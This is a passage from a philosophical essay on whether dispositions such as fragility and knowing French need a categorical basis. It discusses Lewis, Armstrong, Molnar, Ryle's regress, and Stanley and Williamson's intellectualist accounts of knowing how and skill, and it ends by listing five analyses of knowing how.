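Lewis's own solution is to ask what would happen if the glass were struck and *kept* whatever now makes it fragile. In full, his analysis comes to this:

*x* is disposed at *t* to give *M* in *C* ⟺ *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property *B*, and there is a later time *t′*, such that (*x* is in *C* at *t* and keeps *B* until *t′* □→ *C* and *x*'s having *B* together are an *x-complete* cause of *M*)

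For the sorcerer's glass, *B* is presumably its molecular structure. The glass would lose this structure if a stone hit it, but if it kept the structure for long enough, the stone and the structure would together cause it to break. So the glass is fragile. The dead wire on the normal setting has no such property before contact, so it isn't live.

The analysis requires *B* to be a *cause* because otherwise any lasting property would do. For example, a tough glass that would become fragile if struck would then break while keeping its colour, but its colour isn't a basis for fragility. The cause must also be "*x*-complete", meaning that it includes everything intrinsic to *x* that contributes to the effect. Without this requirement, a glass would count as fragile if it had half of what it needs to break and would acquire the other half on being struck.

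Lewis also considers a shorter repair, on which a glass is fragile if it would break if it were struck and its intrinsic character stayed the same. But he objects that a glass whose intrinsic character did not change could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would not break.

Lewis's analysis doesn't give Armstrong evidence that every disposition has a causal basis, let alone a categorical one. It says that a thing has a disposition only if it has an intrinsic property that would help to cause the manifestation, but Lewis assumes this requirement. He says that he finds the arguments for causal bases convincing, and that readers who don't can treat his analysis as covering only the dispositions that have them. He also declines to call the bases categorical, because he doesn't want to decide which properties are dispositional.

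The simple analysis may even be correct for dispositions that have no basis. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield suggests that some dispositions without a localised causal basis may be immune to finks. On Lewis's account, a fink works by removing or supplying a basis, so it would have nothing to work on here. If Handfield is right, finks show that a definition of fragility must mention a basis, but not that every disposition must have one.

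Even for ordinary dispositions, the analysis has trouble with *masks*. If someone swallows a poison and takes an antidote, the poison keeps its basis *B* but doesn't kill them. Lewis replies that we should describe the condition more carefully, as swallowing the poison *without its antidote*. He treats *mimics*, which give the right response for the wrong reason, in a similar way. In an example he takes from Daniel Nolan, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dishes end up broken when struck, but they aren't fragile. Lewis suggests that "fragile" refers to breaking by a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't include the man's intervention. Busck Gundersen (2017) examines a range of such defences and concludes that none of them saves the analysis. Some fail outright, and the others would make Lewis's amendments unnecessary. According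 to *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen have gone back to defending the simple version.

Lewis's insistence that *B* be intrinsic is also open to question. He defends it with the case of Willie, a weak and peaceful man whose very large brother is neither weak nor peaceful. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but Lewis thinks this is due to a disposition of the brother's, not of Willie's. McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic. One of her examples is vulnerability, which a thing can lose when someone builds a fortress around it, even if nothing changes in the thing itself. Both examples are convincing, and ordinary words for dispositions may not all work in the same way.

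### One property or two?

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) convinced Lewis with their arguments in *Three theses about dispositions*. They hold that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and causes nothing itself. They apply this even to dispositions that are irreducibly a matter of chance, such as a radium atom's liability to decay.

Prior and colleagues' case for a causal basis resembles the version of Armstrong's argument that doesn't use truthmakers. When a stone hits a fragile glass and the glass breaks, the stone is not the whole cause, because the same stone would have bounced off a tougher glass. Some property of the fragile glass must have helped cause it to break. Prior and colleagues relied on the simple conditional analysis here, but Lewis thinks this does little harm, since most fragile things do break when struck and it is still reasonable to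 look for a cause.

They hold that the disposition is distinct from its basis, since a glass and a china cup can both be fragile despite having different molecular structures. Both have the *second-order* property of having some structure that would cause them to break if struck. Their most surprising claim is that fragility, as a further property, plays no part in causing the glass to break, because the stone and the molecular structure are together enough to break it.

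Armstrong avoided this conclusion by denying that there are two properties. According to *Dispositions, states and causes*, he took the basis to be a state that we could in principle specify in non-dispositional terms, and he identified a particular object's disposition with that state. The fragility of a glass then helps to break it, because the fragility is the glass's structure. On this view, however, the glass and the cup no longer share their fragility.

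Lewis says that if he had to choose, he would side with Prior over Armstrong, but he doesn't accept that fragility is causally idle. He suggests that when a struck glass breaks, only one event joins with the blow to cause the breaking. That event is the glass's having a certain structure and also, perhaps in a different sense, its having the second-order property. McKitrick also denies that dispositions are causally idle. It would be odd to conclude that no glass has ever broken because it was fragile.

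Mellor also argues against identity using the temperature of a gas, which philosophers often say is the mean kinetic energy of the gas's molecules. A molecule that is momentarily at rest while bouncing off another has no kinetic energy, but it isn't therefore at absolute zero. Temperature belongs to the gas and kinetic energy to the molecules, and Mellor thinks physics relates the *values* of these two properties without making them the same property. He says the same about people and their brains. On this view, John Doe knows French, while the properties that his French depends on belong to his brain cells. Place reaches a similar conclusion from the example of an engine's horsepower, which he takes to be an effect of the engine's construction, not the construction itself.

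All of these positions are compatible with a causal basis that is itself a disposition. We can get from Prior and colleagues' theses to a categorical basis only by applying them repeatedly. If fragility has a distinct causal basis, and this basis is also a disposition, then it must have a distinct basis too. If the theses hold for every disposition, the series can't end in a disposition with no distinct basis, so it either goes on for ever or ends in something categorical. We therefore have to ask whether the theses hold for the smallest things there are.

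### Electrons

An electron repels other electrons. We describe its charge by what it does and would do to other charged things, and as far as physicists know, an electron has no parts. In *Powers* (2003), George Molnar argued that its charge is therefore a disposition with no underlying structure as its basis. Stephen Mumford developed the point in 2006 as the *ungrounded argument*.

Simon Blackburn had argued more generally in "Filling in Space" (1990) that scientists discover only dispositions. A chemist explains why sugar dissolves by describing the bonds between its molecules, which means describing how the molecules hold together and separate. Charges and forces explain the bonds in turn. Each explanation gives us better-understood dispositions, and Blackburn thought that any improvement in physics would give us more of them. If these dispositions had a categorical basis, scientists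 would never describe it.

This reasoning applies to glass as well as electrons. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1973 that a change in molecular structure makes the difference between a fragile glass and a toughened one, and that such a structure seems to be the categorical basis we need for many physical dispositions. Thompson replies that rearranging the molecules would make no difference unless it changed how the forces between them acted. We could know the shape, size and position of every part of the glass at every moment and still be unable to tell what a new blow would do. So an arrangement of molecules may be categorical, but it causes breaking only together with forces, which appear to be dispositions.

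Neil Williams replied to Mumford in 2009 that a particle without parts can still have categorical properties. Mumford's argument rules out a basis in the electron's parts, but the charge might depend on some non-dispositional property of the whole electron. This criticism seems right, since being simple means having no parts, not having few properties. Thompson grants that electrons may have parts after all, but says we should judge this on the evidence and not on a rule that there must always be smaller parts.

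If there is a categorical property of this kind, it is hard to say how it could be responsible for the electron's behaviour. Elizabeth Prior thought the laws of nature connect the two. On her view, a body with the same mass might not have accelerated when pushed if the laws had been different, so its mass can't simply *be* its disposition to accelerate. Thompson objects that on this view the laws just pair a static property with a kind of behaviour. He prefers to say that anything with mass must accelerate when pushed, but that a body with mass might not have had it.

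Some recent defenders of powers look for a middle way, on which a non-dispositional property grounds a disposition because of what the property is like. For example, a ball is plausibly disposed to roll because it is round. This account doesn't work for fundamental categorical properties if, as some philosophers think, they have no character beyond being different from one another. Nothing about such a property could explain why it makes electrons repel rather than attract one another.

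Mackie also opposed real powers because he accepted David Hume's view that there are no logical connections between separate things. If opium contained a power whose presence *entailed* sleep, the power would explain sleep so completely that finding morphine in the opium would add nothing. Thompson replies that we would still have to find out whether this particular lump of powder had the power. This answers part of the objection, but Mackie could still ask how the presence of the power in the powder at noon can guarantee anything about a patient at one o'clock.

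Despite these doubts about powers, Mackie denied that a disposition *must* have a basis. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends the opposite view, that it is a necessary truth that a physical object has each of its dispositions in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic. He reports Mackie's objections, including that two objects could have all the same intrinsic properties but different dispositions, and that one thing might act on another at a distance. McKitrick agrees with Mackie that bare dispositions are possible. No one in this exchange has found a contradiction in the idea of an electron whose charge has no basis, and Hoffman's view requires one. But given Williams's reply, we don't know that the electron's charge actually lacks a basis.

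### French speakers

Nobody thinks that knowing French is a fundamental property of nature. Molnar's argument depends on electrons' having no parts, but people have many parts, some of which change when they learn French. So the argument gives us no reason to think that John Doe's French is bare. In his case, it shows at most that a bare disposition isn't a contradiction, and hence that we can't prove his French has a basis just by reflecting on what a disposition is.

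If John Doe's French were bare, he could have a twin who was like him down to the last molecule, lived in the same surroundings and knew no French. His lessons would have left no trace in him except his readiness to speak and understand the language. Price's remark about ultimate mental dispositions allows for this, but what we know about learning and brain injury is against it. Geach's point about the record of science is also much stronger here than for electrons, because we have long explained the dispositions of complex things by their parts.

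Defenders of powers needn't disagree. Alexander Bird has dismissed as "moonshine" the idea that fundamental powers help us understand large-scale phenomena. Mumford replies that most of the literature on powers, including his own work, applies them to such phenomena. If Bird is right, the debate about electrons has little to do with French speakers. But even if Mumford is right that there are powers above the fundamental level, it doesn't follow that any of those higher-level powers is bare.

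So there is very good reason to think that knowing French has a causal basis. Whether this basis is categorical is a separate question. It presumably includes the arrangement of John Doe's nerve cells, which most people would call categorical, but it also includes how readily each cell fires when its neighbours do, which is a disposition. That disposition depends in turn on the movement of charged particles, which brings us back to the cases Molnar and Williams discuss. Someone who insists that knowing French has a categorical basis at every level is therefore making a claim about charge, which no fact about French speakers can settle.

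Some cases of knowing how may also depend partly on things outside the person. Suppose a woman knows how to log in to her bank account, and the bank changes its procedure overnight. In the morning she no longer knows how to log in, although nothing in her has changed. She still has her disposition to enter the old sequence of numbers, and this may well have a basis in her brain, but her knowing how to log in depended partly on the bank's procedure. Knowing how to speak French is less vulnerable to this kind of change, since a language doesn't change overnight.

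Finally, a basis inside a person need not be a separate part of that person. Mellor points out that we identify a heart by its job, pumping blood, and that we had to discover that a particular organ does this. Our whole body might have circulated the blood by vibrating. Mellor grants that there is plenty of evidence that mental states depend on the brain. But by the same reasoning, we could be certain that something in John Doe accounts for his French and still have to find out whether it is a single structure or many scattered ones that also help him speak English, read maps and remember his telephone number.

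## What do Stanley and Williamson say knowing how is?

Stanley and Williamson are intellectualists, which means they think knowing how to do something is knowing facts. They came to this view by rejecting an argument of Ryle's and by looking closely at sentences such as "John Doe knows how to order lunch". Their theory is about which kind of knowledge knowing how is. They don't argue that if John Doe's French is knowledge of facts, those facts must be in his head, and the basis of his French is whatever keeps them there.

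### Ryle's regress

Ryle's regress of private acts of thinking was aimed at the idea that an act is intelligent because a truth that the agent knows guides it. Considering a truth can itself be stupid, as when a man sees someone drowning and calls a recipe to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version of the argument from three premises:

1. Whenever someone does something, she employs her knowledge of how to do it.
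2. Knowing how to do something is knowing that some proposition is true.
3. Whenever someone employs her knowledge that a proposition is true, she contemplates that proposition.

Suppose a chef makes an omelette. By the first premise, she employs her knowledge of how to make one. By the second, this is knowledge of some proposition, perhaps about eggs and heat. By the third, she contemplates that proposition. But contemplating a proposition is something she does, so she also employs her knowledge of how to contemplate it. This must be knowledge of another proposition, which she has to contemplate too, and so on without end. Chefs do make omelettes, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the second premise, which is intellectualism.

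In "Knowing How" (2001), Stanley and Williamson reply that no single reading of "action" makes the other two premises both true. If tripping over a rug is an action, the first premise is false, because a clumsy man who trips doesn't employ any knowledge of how to trip. A clown who trips on purpose does employ such knowledge, so the first premise is plausible if we restrict it to intentional actions. The regress then continues only if contemplating a proposition is also an intentional action, and in that case the third premise is false. Carl Ginet had pointed out in 1975 that someone leaving a room employs his knowledge that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing, usually without formulating this or any other proposition. We could keep the third premise by using "contemplating" for something that happens in him automatically, but then contemplating is not an intentional action,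 so the first premise doesn't apply to it and the regress stops.

Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, adds that Ryle treats knowing how and knowing that unequally. Ryle allows that a man can exercise his knowledge of how to open a door without a prior act of thought. Stanley sees no reason to deny this of the man's knowledge *that* the door opens when he turns the knob, since the man experiences no difference between the two when he leaves the room. If one kind of knowledge needs a prior act of thought, so does the other, and Ryle faces the regress too.

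Ryle's earlier paper, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, has another version of the regress argument, in which a truth that someone has considered does nothing until a go-between puts it into practice. Because the go-between must both grasp the truth and move the agent, Ryle thinks it would have to divide into a part for each task and a third part to reconcile them, which would then have to divide in the same way. Stanley, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, answers that an automatic mechanism can put the truth into practice. The mechanism needs no intelligence of its own because its operation is not a further action of the agent. Stanley thinks Ryle needs such mechanisms too, because something has to turn a disposition into a movement on a particular occasion.

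Stanley also discusses the pupil who accepts every premise of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. Paul Boghossian holds that understanding the word "if" requires being disposed to make the inferences it allows, which would mean that the pupil doesn't know the "if" statement he recites. Williamson has offered counterexamples to this account, so Stanley doesn't rely on it. He argues instead that if the pupil's trouble is that he fails to apply what he knows, crediting him with knowing how to draw the inference wouldn't solve it, because people can fail to apply that knowledge too. This is less convincing. Someone who knows how to draw an inference may fail to draw it when he is tired, but if he fails every time, we conclude that he doesn't know how. It isn't as clear that we would have to conclude he doesn't know the premises.

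### Remembering the blind spot

Even if we restrict the first premise to intentional actions, we can restate the regress for performances that are intelligent but not intentional, as Brian Weatherson has done. Ellen Fridland has argued along similar lines. For example, a driver who is reversing remembers to check her blind spot. She does not remember intentionally, but remembering at that moment is intelligent. The first premise then becomes the claim that whoever performs *intelligently*, whether intentionally or not, manifests her knowledge of how to do what she is doing.

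The driver knows many maxims about driving, and she deserves credit for the relevant one coming to mind. If applying it is an intelligent performance, that performance manifests further knowing how. For an intellectualist, this further knowing how is knowledge of another truth, which the driver may also apply intelligently or stupidly. Ginet's observation about doors does not help here, since nobody claims that she contemplates anything on purpose.

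The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible answer by separating two senses of "manifest". In one sense, an act manifests knowledge if the knowledge guides it, and in this sense the regress follows. In the other, an act manifests knowledge if the act is evidence of the knowledge. A tree's rings manifest its age in this second sense, although its age doesn't guide them. An intellectualist can say that the driver's timely memory is evidence that she knows how to drive, without saying that knowledge of a further truth guided her to it.

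This stops the regress. But if nothing the driver knows guided her memory, then something other than guidance by a known truth made it intelligent, and Ryle was right that some performances are intelligent without such guidance. An intellectualist can accept this and still hold that knowing how to drive is knowledge of truths. The regress is an objection to a theory of what makes performances intelligent, and it refutes a theory of knowing how only if we also assume that knowing how guides every intelligent performance.

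### From "knows where" to "knows how"

The positive case for intellectualism begins with grammar. According to Stanley, Williamson had already sketched the view in a book review when Stanley assured him that linguists' accounts of questions led to the same result. Their argument has three steps:

1. "Hannah knows how to swim" has the same form as "Hannah knows where to find an Italian newspaper" and "Hannah knows when to leave". In each sentence, a question follows "knows".
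2. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a proposition that answers the question, for example that the kiosk at the station sells them. The leading theories in linguistics treat all sentences of this form in a similar way.
3. "How" is no exception. So Hannah knows how to swim if she knows a proposition that answers the question "How could she swim?"

Such an answer specifies a way of swimming. But "how to swim" leaves two things open, because it has neither a subject nor a verb like "could" or "should". Knowing how to apply for a passport is knowing how *anyone* could apply, whereas when Karl knows how to curl his tongue, he knows how *he* could curl it. "How to" can also mean how one *ought* to do something. For the sort of knowledge that Ryle discussed, Stanley and Williamson take the missing subject to be the person who has the knowledge and the missing verb to be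 something like "could". The result is this analysis:

Stanley and Williamson say that a person *S* knows how to *F* if and only if there is some way *w* such that *S* knows that *w* is a way for *S* to *F*, and *S* thinks of *w* under a practical mode of presentation.

A *practical mode of presentation* is a way of thinking of a method that people have when they can use the method, but not when they have only seen others use it.

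The grammar also helps explain two of Ryle's observations. Ryle noticed that nobody speaks of "believing how" to do something, and took this as a sign that knowing how differs from knowing that. But nobody speaks of "believing where" or "believing when" either, because "believe" doesn't combine with questions. Ryle also thought that a boy can know in part how to play chess, but can't know in part that Sussex is an English county. Stanley points out that a man can know in part where someone went if he knows two of the three places she visited, although what he knows is just two facts.

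A stronger objection comes from other languages. In French, someone who knows how to swim *sait nager*, literally "knows to swim". The phrase contains no word for "how" and does not look like a question. Starting from French grammar, we might have concluded that knowing how relates a person to an activity, much as Ryle supposed. Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, for knowing how to swim. This is awkward for Stanley because he appeals to translation himself. He notes that French uses *savoir* for knowing that and knowing where, but *connaître* for knowing a person. He thinks many languages would have different verbs for knowing that and knowing where if people regarded them as clearly distinct.

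According to Kent Bach's review of *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stanley replies by going through five forms that such sentences take in a wide range of languages and giving each the same content as the English sentence with "how". This shows that the French sentence *could* ascribe knowledge of a proposition. But if a French sentence can contain a question that doesn't show in its grammar, "how to swim" could equally look like a question in English when it isn't one. An argument from grammar to the nature of knowing how needs a reason to trust English more than French or Russian, and the first step of this argument doesn't supply one.

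Bach finds a similar problem within English. We say "I ate what she cooked", where "what she cooked" looks like a question but refers to some food. "How to swim" might similarly refer to a way of swimming. We can say that Michael knows four ways to swim, or that he knows how to swim in four ways, but not that he knows when to fly to London at three times. So "how" may not behave like "when". If Michael knows a way of swimming and not a proposition about it, this favours Bengson and Moffett, who think that knowing how is a matter of grasping a way of doing something.

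Even if the grammatical argument succeeds, it establishes only what speakers ascribe to Hannah. Stanley accepts that research on the mind could in principle show that knowing how is "the phlogiston of folk psychology". People once thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, a substance that chemists eventually found did not exist.

### The stroke at the poolside

A man who can't swim stands by a pool with an instructor, who points to a swimmer and says, "That is a way you could swim too." The instructor is right, and the man believes her. He now knows, of a way of swimming, that it is a way for him to swim, but he would still drown if someone pushed him into the water.

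The practical mode of presentation is supposed to deal with this case. Philosophers who follow Gottlob Frege hold that we can think of one thing in different ways, and that how we think of it affects what we do. For example, a man looking in a mirror may see that someone's trousers are on fire without realising that he is looking at himself. He thinks of the person he sees as "that man" and not as "me", so he doesn't reach for water. Likewise, the man at the poolside thinks of the stroke as "what she is doing", whereas the swimmer thinks of it in a practical way.

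Many critics find the notion of a practical way of thinking obscure. If it is just whatever separates the swimmer from the man at the poolside, then saying that the man lacks it only repeats that he doesn't know how to swim. John Koethe worries that using the notion covertly brings knowing how back into the analysis. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes can't solve the problem of people who know the right proposition without knowing how. Bach complains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Stanley argues at length that we need practical ways of thinking but says little about what they are.

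Stanley considered another answer, which depends on the meaning of "could". The man knows that this is how he could swim *after training*, but to know how to swim, he would need to know a way he could swim in his present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this answer on a variant of the case that draws on Glick's work. A skilled swimmer forgets how she swims, but her physical state hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state. She would still drown if she got in the water. It is a little strained to say that someone who would drown is still able to swim, but the case shows that specifying the right physical state is not enough, because she knows the right proposition and still thinks of the stroke as a spectator would.

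Carlotta Pavese's account of practical thinking, the most detailed one, models it on computer programs. Frege called a way of thinking of something a *sense*, and held that a sense determines what it is a sense of. Similarly, a program determines an output. It also breaks the task down into the smallest operations the system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. For example, a machine that can add and count, but not multiply, can find seven times six by running a program that starts from zero and adds seven six times. The instruction "multiply seven by six" specifies the same result, but this machine can't execute it.

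On Pavese's account, someone who has a *practical sense* of the breaststroke represents it through instructions that she can execute, down to the smallest. The man at the poolside may be able to describe the stroke perfectly, but his description includes steps like "breathe out as your arms go forward", which he can't yet carry out as part of the stroke. This makes a practical mode much less mysterious and helps explain why the swimmer's way of thinking is useful in the water. It also implies that anyone who represents a task practically can perform it, which is hard to reconcile with people who seem to know how to do things they can't do, such as a pianist who has injured her hands.

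Pavese's model also suggests that a basis for knowing how might be organised in steps, as Vera's way of winning her rook ending is, rather than being just a list of results. But the model explains a complex ability by simpler abilities, and the simplest operations are just things that the system can do. Bach raises a related difficulty about ringing a doorbell. A woman knows that she can ring it by pressing the button, and that she can press the button by pushing with her finger. There seems to be no further method by which she pushes with her finger, so it is unclear what way *w* she would have to know about. At this level, an intellectualist may have to admit an ability that isn't knowledge of a method. The model leaves open whether that ability has a categorical basis, which is a question about muscles and nerves.

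### Skill as a disposition to know

*Skill* (2017) is about something broader than knowing how. A basketball player needs to know how to jump, but also when to jump and where to go when a defender blocks her. A skilled interrogator knows whether a suspect is lying, and a skilled cook knows whether the soup is ready. Stanley and Williamson propose that being skilled at something is being disposed to form knowledge fit to guide one in doing it. On their view, a skill is a disposition to acquire many pieces of knowledge as they become useful, rather than a piece of knowledge itself.

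They support this with research on cricket. A ball may reach the batsman at up to 160 kilometres an hour, so he has to start judging its path before the bowler releases it. Advanced players judge the path from the movement of the bowler's arm and hand, mostly between when his front foot lands and when he releases the ball. Skilled players pick up this information differently from novices, and elite players differently from skilled ones. Stanley and Williamson find it natural to describe these players as disposed to know where the ball will go.

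We would usually say that a batsman's skill manifests itself in his strokes, not in what he knows, so Stanley and Williamson distinguish two senses of "manifestation". In the first, a disposition to do something manifests itself only in doing that thing, and a disposition to know only in knowledge. In the second, a disposition can manifest itself in many other ways. A vase's fragility manifests itself in the first sense when the vase breaks, and in the second when someone writes "Handle with care" on the crate. A stroke manifests the batsman's skill in the second sense, because knowledge that came from his skill guides it. This allows for Aristotle's point that people can show skill by *not* doing the thing well, since only a very good player can lose on purpose without anyone noticing.

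The theory also separates skill from strength and speed. If two people lift weights with the same technique, but one can lift 100 pounds and the other 150, they are equally skilled but not equally able. On this theory, they are disposed to know the same things about how to grip the bar and when to use their full force, and only their muscles differ. This is a good objection to the view that skill is just ability. It is less effective against Ryle, whose marksman shows his skill by allowing for the wind and correcting his next shot, not by his strength.

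Ryle also objected that a person learns a truth at a particular moment but acquires a skill gradually. Stanley and Williamson answer that dispositions come in degrees. A player can improve by becoming disposed to know the relevant facts sooner, or to know more or better ones. Someone who reads a serve more fully but more slowly than before has improved in one respect and declined in another, and there may be no correct way to combine the two into an overall measure.

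The main objection to this view is that experts cope with situations nobody has met before. Hubert Dreyfus compared rules to training wheels, which a child has to take off to ride a bicycle well. He also cited Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees, who began to throw wildly after fielding easy balls, when he had time to think about the mechanics of throwing. Knoblauch could still field difficult balls, which left him no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that thought undermines expertise and that experts do not act on reasons at all.

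Stanley and Williamson reply that Dreyfus assumes every reason must be a general rule that the expert knew beforehand. A good conversationalist knows at one moment that she should speak now, and a minute later that she should stop, without knowing a rule for when to speak. An archer couldn't use a general formula to hit this target in this wind unless he also knew how it applied to the bow in his hands. If a skill is a disposition to form such knowledge on the spot, we should expect an expert to know new things in new situations. Stanley thinks Knoblauch's knowledge would have guided his throws directly if a separate act of reflection hadn't interfered.

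This is a good answer to Dreyfus's argument, but it leaves the skilled person's disposition unexplained. Bach, reviewing the earlier theory in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, had asked how knowing a way to catch a ball could account for all the corrections a fielder makes while he runs. On the 2017 theory, the fielder is disposed to know what to do at each step, but Stanley and Williamson don't try to explain why. They avoid calling this disposition a *competence*, because if being skilled at tennis meant being skilled at acquiring knowledge about tennis, that skill would require another. They compare it instead to fragility, which is a disposition but not a skill. So they avoid a regress much as Ryle did, by ending with a disposition that needs no further intelligence behind it.

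Stanley and Williamson raise the worry that their view concedes too much to Ryle. They agree with him that nearly every skill is a multi-track disposition, but disagree about what it is a disposition to do. Ryle takes a marksman's skill to be a readiness to shoot, correct, advise and criticise in the right ways. Stanley and Williamson take it to be a readiness to know things, and hold that the marksman's shots and advice express his skill only because this knowledge guides them.

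### What they require of a basis

So far, nothing in the theory requires a categorical basis. Lewis's repair to the simple conditional analysis would give every skill an intrinsic causal basis, but Stanley and Williamson say they find none of the repairs persuasive, so they aren't relying on his. They also say that a skill is a standing state, but this commits them only to the claim that skills persist.

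Stanley and Williamson mention bases only once, in the note about what individuates dispositions, where they discuss a puzzle about colour. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees red, she seems to learn something, and Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Lewis replied that she learns no new fact and only gains know-how, such as how to imagine red. Stanley and Williamson object that such an ability is a disposition to know, so a new one must give her knowledge she didn't have. They allow in the note that if dispositions with different bases are different dispositions, Mary could gain a new disposition to know things she already knew. They doubt that Lewis meant this, and they leave open whether bases individuate dispositions.

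Stanley comes closest to demanding a basis in the first chapter of *Know How*, where he writes that Ryle's picture is widely thought implausible because it involves dispositions with no categorical basis. He then adds, "But that is not the crucial point." His main point is that knowing how and knowing that are alike in this respect. If people can act on their knowing how with no categorical cause behind the action, they can act on their knowledge of facts in the same way. If intentional actions do have inner categorical causes, that holds for actions expressing either kind of knowledge. He illustrates the second possibility with Fodor's story about a little man in the head who fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* from his library and presses buttons according to its instructions.

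Stanley compares the mind with a fragile glass to answer Ryle's worry that we could never know whether other people had the inner states that Ryle's opponents believed in. Stanley supposes for the sake of argument that believing something is having a certain sentence in a "belief box", and points out that we could find out whether a person has that sentence there from their behaviour or from neuroscience. If he is right, we could know about categorical mental states if there are any, but it doesn't follow that there are.

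"Knowing How" (2001) contains no stronger demand. Stanley and Williamson do connect knowledge with dispositions there, but in the opposite direction, since they hold that nobody can think practically about a way of acting without having certain complex dispositions. They don't add that those dispositions need a categorical basis. Armstrong's argument that a true statement about a disposition needs something non-dispositional to make it true doesn't appear in any of these works. Both intellectualists and people who think that knowing how is just an ability can accept that argument.

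### Is knowing a fact a disposition?

One could still argue from intellectualism to a categorical basis by adding the premise that knowledge of a fact is categorical. The example of the notebook in John Doe's head depended on this premise. But several philosophers who accept that people know facts think this knowledge is a disposition.

Stanley quotes Robert Stalnaker's account, on which a belief is a disposition to act in ways that would tend to get the believer what she wants if it and her other beliefs were true. For example, John Doe believes that *gare* means "station" if, among other things, he is disposed to follow signs marked *gare* when he wants a train. Stanley suggests that knowledge could then be a true belief of this sort acquired from, say, a reliable source. He doesn't commit himself to this view, but he uses it to show that knowledge of facts can be as closely connected to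 action as Ryle's knowing how.

Stanley and Williamson report in a note that Stalnaker concluded in a 2012 paper that, on a plausible view of what it is to know a proposition, someone who says that skilled action manifests such knowledge is not an intellectualist in Ryle's sense. This is presumably because Ryle's opponents thought of knowing a truth as having it available for contemplation, whereas on Stalnaker's account knowing it is itself a readiness to act. Stanley and Williamson say only that their theory vindicates the "letter" of what Ryle called intellectualism.

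Ryle and Cook Wilson also took knowledge of a fact to be a capacity, but disagreed about what it is a capacity *for*. Longworth explains Ryle's side with an example of Jennifer Hornsby's. Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because a friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is, and only wants to keep Edmund away from the middle. By chance, the ice there is thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he *believes* that the ice is thin, but not because it *is* thin. To act in the light of the fact, he would have to know it. On a reading of Ryle that Longworth takes from John Hyman and Michael Kremer, knowledge is a capacity to act, think and feel in the light of a fact.

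Longworth thinks the example supports the claim that whoever acts in the light of a fact knows that fact, but doesn't establish Ryle's view that knowing the fact is, in itself, a capacity to act in the light of it. Cook Wilson could say that knowledge is more like sight. Sight is a capacity to see things, and people who can also walk can use what they see to avoid holes in the road. In the same way, Edmund's knowledge might be only a capacity to be consciously aware that the ice is thin, which becomes useful because he can also skate and wants to stay dry. Longworth leaves the choice between the two views open.

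The conscious awareness of a fact that Cook Wilson's view appeals to is the manifestation of knowledge, as breaking is the manifestation of brittleness. It may seem to offer a categorical basis because it actually happens in a person and isn't just something that would happen. But John Doe isn't aware of any fact about French while he is in a dreamless sleep, so his awareness can't be the basis of what he knows then. On either view, knowledge also requires something that no basis inside a person could supply on its own. For example, Edmund can't know that the ice is thin unless the ice, which is outside him, is thin.

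Someone can reject all three accounts and hold that a known fact is a sentence stored in the brain, as in Fodor's story or the belief box. Intellectualism would then give us a basis that might well be categorical, but this basis would come from the theory of storage, which needs its own evidence. If Stalnaker is right instead, a skill of the kind Stanley and Williamson describe is a disposition to acquire further dispositions. One could accept everything they say about the batsman and his knowledge of where the ball will land, and still ask whether each disposition has a categorical basis.

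## Is knowing how an ability, and what remains when the ability is lost?

Ryle thought that knowing how requires more than a bare ability, though critics often attribute to him the view that knowing how to swim is just being able to swim. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that the exercises of knowing how are "observances of rules or canons", which a bare ability need not involve. Philosophers sympathetic to Ryle have since proposed several accounts between his view and the one critics attribute to him. They needed to, because people sometimes seem able to do things that they don't know how to do, and sometimes seem to know how to do things that they can't.

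In the most troublesome case, from Stanley and Williamson's 2001 paper, a master pianist loses both arms in a car accident. She can no longer play, but they think she still knows how. If they are right, her knowledge may seem to have survived somewhere inside her.

### Five analyses

The simplest view is the *bare ability* analysis:

*S* knows how to *F* ⟺ *S* is able to *F*

Glick defends a qualified version of it in *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012), mainly by appealing to what happens when people learn to do things.

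Katherine Hawley proposed in 2003 that knowing how requires success in cases that may never arise. John Williams (2008), in *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How*, states her condition roughly like this:

*S* knows how to *F* in circumstances *C* only if (*S* tries to *F* in *C* □→ *S* succeeds)

A woman who has never changed a wheel can meet this condition, since she might succeed if she tried. Hawley did not think the condition was sufficient. According to *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success* (Ludușan, 2020), she held that success needs some "warrant" to count as knowing how, much as a true belief needs justification to count as knowledge.

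Kieran Setiya ties knowing how to intention. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, presents Setiya's 2012 view as the claim that knowing how to do something is being able to do it intentionally. As a disposition, this becomes:

*S* knows how to *F* ⟺ *S* is disposed, on intending to *F*, to *F* under the guidance of that intention

Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, argues that intellectualists and their opponents have each mistaken one ingredient of knowing how for the whole. He combines the ingredients:

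*S* knows how to *F* ⟺ *S* is able to *F* well because *S*'s understanding of what that takes guides what *S* does

Finally, Habgood-Coote, in *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions*, takes knowing how to be an ability to answer a question "on the fly":

*S* knows how to *F* ⟺ for each practical situation in some relevant class, *S* can work out, in the process of acting, a detailed answer to the question how to *F* in that situation

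The answer need not be in words. A climber may be able to work out how to climb a wall only when the holds are in front of her. This is close to Stanley and Williamson's later account of skill as a disposition to know. But Habgood-Coote objects that on their account the skill lasts while the knowledge it produces is only sometimes present, so a swimmer sitting on her sofa might have the skill of swimming without knowing how to swim.

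The table shows whether the person in each of four cases knows how, according to each analysis.

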